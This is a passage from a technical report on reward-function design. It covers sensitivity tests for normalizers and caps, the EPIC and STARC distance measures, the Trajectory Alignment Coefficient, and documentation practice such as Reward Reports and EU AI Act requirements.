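| None | 4.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Speed feature × 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Speed feature × ½ | 12 | 1.7 |
| Jerk feature × 2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Jerk feature × ½, or an outlier that doubles the range of jerk | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Division by the maximum (40 m/s and 6 m/s³) | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Division by the standard deviation (6 m/s and 0.75 m/s³) | 1.6 | 1.5 |
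| Cap on jerk at 3 m/s³ | 5.3 below the cap, 0 above | 3.1 below the cap, 0 above |

With 20 answers of each kind, the exchange rate ranges from 1.6 to 12 m/s, although the passenger's answers are the same in every row. In the original highway example, trajectory B is 3 m/s faster and has one more unit of jerk, so the car takes B in some rows and A in others. With 2,000 answers, rescaling and changing the normalizer hardly matter.

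The cap still affects the learned weight with 2,000 answers. It records a jerk of 4 m/s³ as 3, which halves its difference from a jerk of 2, so the learner has to double the weight to explain the same answers. The car then gives jolts below the cap about twice the weight the passenger does, and gives no weight to how far a jolt exceeds the cap.

Changing the normalizer can also change the strength of the penalty. Dividing by standard deviations makes the stored features five and eight times larger than dividing by ranges, so the penalty on a given exchange rate becomes much weaker. To see the effect of the normalizer alone, the designer should retune the penalty strength for each version, for example by picking the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out answers.

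For a reward with a similarity kernel, the equivalent test varies the length scale, as in the earlier cruising-speed example. For language models, a developer can double one reward's scale and recalculate the advantages of recorded answers without training. If the advantages don't change, the algorithm is normalizing that reward separately.

These tests require the original data and enough computing power to repeat the fit, which is little for a linear reward but a lot for a large network. They show how much the result depends on a particular choice, but they miss errors that all the versions share. For example, if nobody measured splashing, every refit gives it a weight of zero.

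### Trying every reasonable combination

Testing one change at a time can miss how choices reinforce or cancel each other. A multiverse analysis fits the reward under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results.

For the passenger with 20 answers of each kind, a designer might try every combination of the three normalizers in the table, data with or without the outlier, and jerk with or without the cap. The 12 resulting reward functions have exchange rates between 1.6 and 8.1 m/s for jerks below the cap. Four of them send the car along trajectory B and eight along A. With 2,000 answers, the exchange rates are near 1.5 m/s without the cap and near 3 m/s with it. More data would therefore make the choice of normalizer and the treatment of the outlier unimportant, but the designer would still have to justify the cap. A designer can learn this before collecting any data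 by simulating the answers of a passenger with known preferences.

The number of results favoring trajectory A depends on which options the designer listed, and adding several similar normalizers would change it, so the eight results for A don't mean that it has a two-thirds chance of being right. Deciding which combinations are reasonable can also involve a value judgment, especially for caps on harm.

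Statisticians run similar tests on composite indicators, which combine several measurements into one score, as the HDI does. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes earlier work that varied the treatment of missing data, the weights, the aggregation method and the list of variables.

The summary of such a test can hide important changes. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI, reports results under several alternative sets of weights. Under the most extreme set, the ranking correlated at 0.957 with the original, yet ten jurisdictions changed tier. Similarly, a reward function's ranking of thousands of trajectories could stay almost the same while the car's decision changes in a few close cases, so a multiverse analysis should report decisions as well as correlations.

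### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing exchange rates one by one is impractical when a reward has dozens of features or comes from a network whose features have no names. Subtracting one reward function from another is not enough to compare them, because doubling every reward in one of them changes the difference without changing the best behavior.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The distance does not change under positive scaling or under shaping, which can move a penalty from one state to another without changing which policy is best, as in the gravel-road example.

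To remove shaping, EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Anything that shaping adds to the original reward cancels against these averages. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

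EPIC can detect differences that don't show up in a trained system's behavior. In a small grid world, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best route as long as the agent always moves where it intends to. If it sometimes slips, only one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

EPIC compares rewards using a correlation, which divides each reward by its standard deviation, so it contains a normalizer that depends on the sample. For example, one reward for the highway car might trade a unit of jerk for 1.5 m/s of speed, and another might trade it for 4 m/s. If we ignore shaping and assume that speed and jerk are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 6 m/s and 0.75 m/s³, the distance between the two rewards is 0.14. On rougher roads, where the standard deviation of jerk is 3 m/s³, the distance rises to 0.23.

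The sample can also leave out the cases that matter. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one everywhere except near a distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The table shows Mirage's distance from the true reward, and the distance for a reward learned from examples labeled with the true reward.

| Source of the sampled transitions | Distance of Mirage | Distance of the learned reward |
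|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| An expert | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.026 |

Agents trained on Mirage did badly, averaging −30.4, compared with −5.5 for agents trained on the learned reward. Yet only the mixture shows that Mirage is worse, because random actions and expert driving rarely or never reach the distant spot. Similarly, a sample of ordinary trips could fail to distinguish two driving rewards that differ only in how they score near-crashes.

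However, broader sampling can include impossible transitions. EPIC often evaluates rewards on them because it draws its states independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions because its training data contain nothing similar.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that take the environment's dynamics into account. A STARC distance first removes shaping and any differences that average out over the possible next states. It then divides each reward by a measure of its size and computes how far apart the results are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. The paper also proves that the distance gives upper and lower bounds, up to constant factors, on the worst-case loss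 under one reward when a system follows the other.

The constant factors mean the choice of normalizer can matter. Skalse and colleagues measured how well many distances correlated with the actual loss from optimizing the wrong reward in randomly generated environments. EPIC's correlation was 0.778. A STARC distance with the same measure of size reached 0.856, and with a different measure of size it reached 0.873. Changing the measures used in EPIC cut its correlation to 0.052. Anyone reporting such a distance should therefore say how they normalized it.

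Computing a STARC distance requires a way to sample what happens after each action, and estimates from samples can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself at about 0.9, although the true distance is zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with an added second target and 1.71 for the reward with its sign reversed. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but they can't show that two rewards are equivalent.

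EPIC and STARC also need a second reward to compare with. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in a large group of similar ones. This is reasonable if the methods make independent errors. But if every method uses the same cap on jerk, their rewards may be similar and all wrong about severe jolts.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

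A designer can also compare a reward directly with people's judgments. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which checks whether a person and a reward function rank pairs of outcomes the same way:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Rescaling the reward does not change the coefficient, and neither does shaping if the trajectories have the same starting conditions.

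In their driving example, a successful drive scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected score of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but a cautious person would not. The reward and the cautious person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A reward that misordered only a trivial pair would also score 0.67, because every pair counts equally. The indifference test is more informative here because it shows that this reward ranks any drive with more than an 83% chance of success above staying parked.

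The coefficient can reveal clipping if the comparisons include cases beyond the limit. Suppose a person ranks ten pairs of rides and a cap on jerk makes two of the pairs tie. If the reward orders the other eight correctly, the coefficient is 8/√(10·8), or 0.89. If no ride exceeds the cap, the coefficient is 1 and does not reveal the cap.

Muslimani and colleagues had 11 practitioners choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues had used. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the same task metric that the researchers used to judge the agents. A real expert's ranking would probably be less reliable.

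*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, avoids this problem. In the study, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, using comparisons between pairs of trajectories that one of the researchers had judged by hand. Everyone could see the total reward of both trajectories in each pair, and six people also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Those who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

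The follow-up assumes that the eight given features are sufficient. If no set of weights brings the coefficient close to 1, a feature may be missing or the person's answers may be inconsistent, and the coefficient alone isn't enough to determine which. The 2026 paper also introduces a way to train reward models to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient. A designer who does this needs separate comparisons for testing, because a high score on the training comparisons would prove little.

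### Stated weights and actual influence

A weight shows how a feature trades against others, but not how much it contributes to differences between the scores. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli measure that contribution by a variable's main effect, which is the average share of the score's variance that would disappear if the variable were held constant:

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y).

Here y is the total score, x is the variable, and E[y | x] is the average score among cases with the same x. If the features are uncorrelated and the score is a weighted sum, S is the variable's squared weight times its variance, divided by the variance of the score. With the highway car's original weights of 0.2 for speed and −0.5 for jerk, and standard deviations of 6 m/s and 0.75 m/s³, speed accounts for 91% of the variance and jerk for 9%, although jerk's weight is larger in magnitude. On rough roads, where jerk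 has a standard deviation of 3 m/s³, it would account for 61%.

Even after features are standardized, correlations between them can make their influence on a score differ from their weights. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work, all with the same variance. If teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has a main effect of 66%, compared with 23% for publications. A similar correlation between acceleration and jerk would increase the influence of ride comfort on a driving score.

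In published indicators, a variable's weight can differ widely from its main effect. The four variables in the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33%, but each had a main effect of about 80% because they rise and fall together. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the combined main effects. An index of sustainable societies gave equal weights to the sustainable use of resources and to a category called "Sustainable World", but sustainable use of resources had a main effect of roughly two-thirds and "Sustainable World" a tenth or less, because some of the index's components are negatively correlated.

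Adjusting the weights doesn't always give each variable its declared importance. Paruolo and colleagues used a linear approximation to look for weights that would do this in five of the indicators, and found all-positive weights only for the sustainability index. The other four would need negative weights on some variables, so a better score on those variables would lower a country's or university's total.

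This analysis needs only the scores and the variables behind them, without any refitting. It catches features that have much more or less influence than their designer intended. But a feature's effect on the variance of the scores is a poor guide to how much it should matter, especially for rare harms. If none of the recorded drives includes a crash, the crash feature has a main effect of zero whether its weight is −10 or −1,000, even though that weight may be what keeps the car from crashing.

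## Documentation: what a record of a learned objective should state

Anyone who wants to run the tests in the previous section needs the full reward formula, including its divisors, curves and caps. Published descriptions often omit some of these, and Knox and colleagues had to write to researchers for missing details that a standard record could supply.

### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes one such record, the Reward Report, so that outsiders could audit a system's design choices and challenge them in court. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides a template with six sections.

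| Section | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward function is in use |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, metrics left out but still monitored, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests the system affects, and how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward, measured its components and trained the system |
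| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, and a log of changes |

The change log is the main difference from earlier formats such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time. Developers log each update and the reason for it. They also list events that should trigger a new version of the report, such as a safety metric crossing a set limit.

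The paper includes reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. For the chatbot, Gilbert and colleagues highlight four questions: which metrics measure its performance, how often Meta will retrain it, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who can influence its design or veto its operation. They give conversation length and the ratio of negative to positive feedback as possible metrics. The four questions don't cover how much longer a conversation has to be to make up for one more complaint.

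The template might reveal a normalizer, because designers filling it in say whether they scaled several terms to combine them and answer "how was the scaling decided?" A designer of the highway model could truthfully answer, "We divided each feature by its maximum to make the weights comparable." But without the maximums and the dataset they came from, a reader could not tell whether one driver braking for a dog had halved the favored exchange rate between speed and jerk.

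The template is more likely to miss a cap. Its closest question covers only engineering tricks, such as normalization and loss bounds, that have "a surprisingly strong impact on performance." A cap on jerk could leave every performance metric unchanged and still remove the extra penalty for the worst jolts. Designers who copied a default may also not know that it matters.

None of the questions is specifically about response curves, penalties on weights or exchange rates. A designer could fill in every section without mentioning them, although a careful one could include them all.

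### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. Annex IV lists the required contents for high-risk systems. Providers must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made," state "what the system is designed to optimise for," and explain "the relevance of the different parameters." Annex XI has nearly the same wording for general-purpose models.

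Neither annex mentions rewards, scaling or clipping. A regulator could reasonably treat a divisor that changes a car's decisions as a key design choice, but a provider might not. "Parameters" is also ambiguous, because in machine learning it often means the billions of numbers inside a network. Annex IV is more specific about data. Where relevant, it requires the provider to describe how it cleaned the data, for example by detecting outliers, so the documentation might show whether the driver who braked for the dog stayed in the dataset. The provider must also describe relevant changes to the system over its lifetime.

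Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left both annexes unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

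| System | Documentation rules | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models released in the EU since August 2, 2025 | Annex XI | Already in force |
| General-purpose models released earlier | Annex XI | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | Annex IV | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Annex IV | August 2, 2028 |
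| High-risk AI in cars and machinery | Separate rules for each sector | Depends on the sector |

The dates for general-purpose models come from the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

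The Act's documentation rules therefore don't directly cover driving planners or most walking robots. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements for machinery that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

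The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary compliance form. The form recommends about 400 words on the whole training process and 200 on how and why the developer made the key choices. Its sample answer says that the developer trained the model on human preferences "to align the model with human values," but does not describe a reward. A developer could follow this example without disclosing how the reward trades one goal against another.

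The answers about training are also confidential. Regulators can see them on request, but companies that build products on the model do not receive them through the form. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the answers. It requires developers to keep old versions for ten years after the model's release, so a regulator could compare descriptions over time.

### What developers publish

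Published detail varies widely. The *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* gives the width and weight of each tracking term, so readers can work out how its humanoid's reward trades position errors against velocity errors. Papers on language models can be equally explicit. Hu and colleagues, for example, list the seven weights in their programming reward and explain the divisor.

Developers publish less about some commercial models. The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the training methods for GPT-5.6 as undisclosed. It reports that OpenAI rewarded reasoning that led to successful output, and that the company described the models' guardrails in detail. From this, readers can learn that OpenAI rewarded success, but not how much weight it gave success relative to brevity or caution.

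A developer can also name a tradeoff without quantifying it. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a key technical challenge in developing its model MAI-Thinking-1 as balancing helpfulness with safety, which requires refusing some requests. To document such a balance, a developer would have to state how much lost helpfulness a given gain in safety offsets in the reward.

These examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that researchers can publish the numbers, at least when they want others to reproduce their method.

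### A sample record

The table below is a sample record for Huang and colleagues' highway model, with weights for one driver. Entries in italics are invented for illustration. The researchers made all the choices, but a company's record should name the person or team responsible for each one.

| Item | Entry | Reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predicting what a driver on a Los Angeles highway will do over five seconds | Research goal |
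| Features | Speed, longitudinal and lateral acceleration, jerk, risk to the front and rear, collision, braking forced on other cars | *Expected to influence drivers* |
| Known omissions | Noise, fuel, traffic law, whether the gap to the car ahead is closing | *Hard to measure or considered minor* |
| Units | Meters and seconds | Convention |
| Normalizer | Each feature's largest value in the dataset; *40 m/s for average speed and 10 m/s³ for average jerk, both from generated trajectories* | *Similar sizes make fitting easier* |
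| Response curves | Speed unchanged; risk is exp(−headway in seconds), so a small cut in headway adds 2.7 times as much risk at 1 second as at 2 | *Assumed to suit all drivers* |
| Clipping | No cap on speed or jerk | *No faulty readings found* |
| Fixed weight | −10 for collision | More accurate predictions than with a learned weight |
| Penalty on weights | 0.01 times the sum of squared weights | Best fit among three candidates |
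| Learned weights | *8 for speed, −5 for jerk* | The driver's 35 recorded trajectories |
| Exchange rates | *2.5 m/s of speed offsets 1 m/s³ of jerk; 0.5 m/s offsets a 1% risk of a full collision* | Calculated from the entries above |
| Tests run | Average error in final position across drivers: 2.07 meters, or 2.20 without the feature for braking forced on others | Recorded driving |
| Tests needed before controlling a car | Refitting with each feature doubled and halved; comparing accepted crash risk with accident statistics | Prediction tests don't show whether the tradeoffs are acceptable |

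The exchange rates are the most useful entry for a reader who isn't an engineer. Here they show that a car would accept a 1% risk of a full collision to drive 0.5 m/s faster, which gains it 2.5 meters over five seconds. Almost anyone can see that this is unacceptable without knowing what a normalizer is. The problem is harder to see from the weights alone, because a collision weight of −10 may look strict next to weights of 8 and −5.

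A record for a language model should also state whether the developer normalizes rewards before or after adding them, and whether the standard deviations come from each group of answers or the whole batch. If each reward has its own divisor for every prompt, a single exchange rate isn't enough, so the developer could report the median effective weight of each reward and its range across prompts, both early and late in training.

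### Limits of documentation

Most entries in such a record take little work to produce. For a linear reward, they come directly from the code, and exchange rates are quick to calculate. Refitting a large reward model several times takes much more computation, so its developer may be able to test only a few choices. The amended AI Act lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form. The Commission could include exchange rates in it, but a shorter form might leave less room for them.

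Secrecy is harder to resolve. A developer may regard its reward formula as a trade secret, especially if finding the right weights took many expensive training runs. Publishing only the exchange rates and caps, without the code or data, would reveal less, though competitors could still learn from them. Confidential disclosure to a regulator protects the developer better, but a cyclist who bears the risk of a car's tradeoffs then can't see the numbers or object to them.

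A record can also become outdated without anyone editing the code. With running z-scores, for example, the favored exchange rates shift as the system learns, and a change log that lists only engineers' edits would not show this. Developers could have the training program record the exchange rates, and update the report whenever a rate changes by more than, say, 10%.

Developers can also fill in a form without telling readers much. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) write that US environmental impact statements, mandatory since 1970, often ended up justifying projects instead of holding anyone accountable for their effects. They warn that Canada's assessment form for government algorithms, which relies heavily on yes-or-no questions, may be mainly a rubber stamp. China requires companies to explain their algorithms in short answers, but two outside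 scholars found a partly public filing on Weibo's "hot search" list so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

Requiring developers to state exchange rates as numbers would make vague answers harder to give, because an outsider with the formula can check the numbers. But developers could still choose flattering tradeoffs to report, such as speed against jerk but not speed against crashes. A regulator could prevent this by specifying which tradeoffs every driving system's record must include.

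US agencies had to respond to every public comment on their impact statements. This seems to have helped by opening up their decision-making, although the volume became hard to manage, with one project in 2020 drawing about 59,000 comments. Reward Reports include a question about how people can contest a system's decisions, but neither annex of the AI Act provides for public comments on the documentation.

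There is little evidence that such records change decisions. Mehta and colleagues, who include one of the creators of Reward Reports, offer arguments and case studies but don't measure effects. They also criticize Reward Reports for not tracking a system's performance continuously. The closest experimental evidence may be a study by Muslimani and colleagues, in which practitioners chose better rewards when they could see how well each one matched an expert's ranking. But they used that tool during design, and people may pay less attention to a document they fill in afterward. A more direct test would ask two groups of engineers to approve or reject the same planners, showing both groups the weights but only one group the exchange rates.
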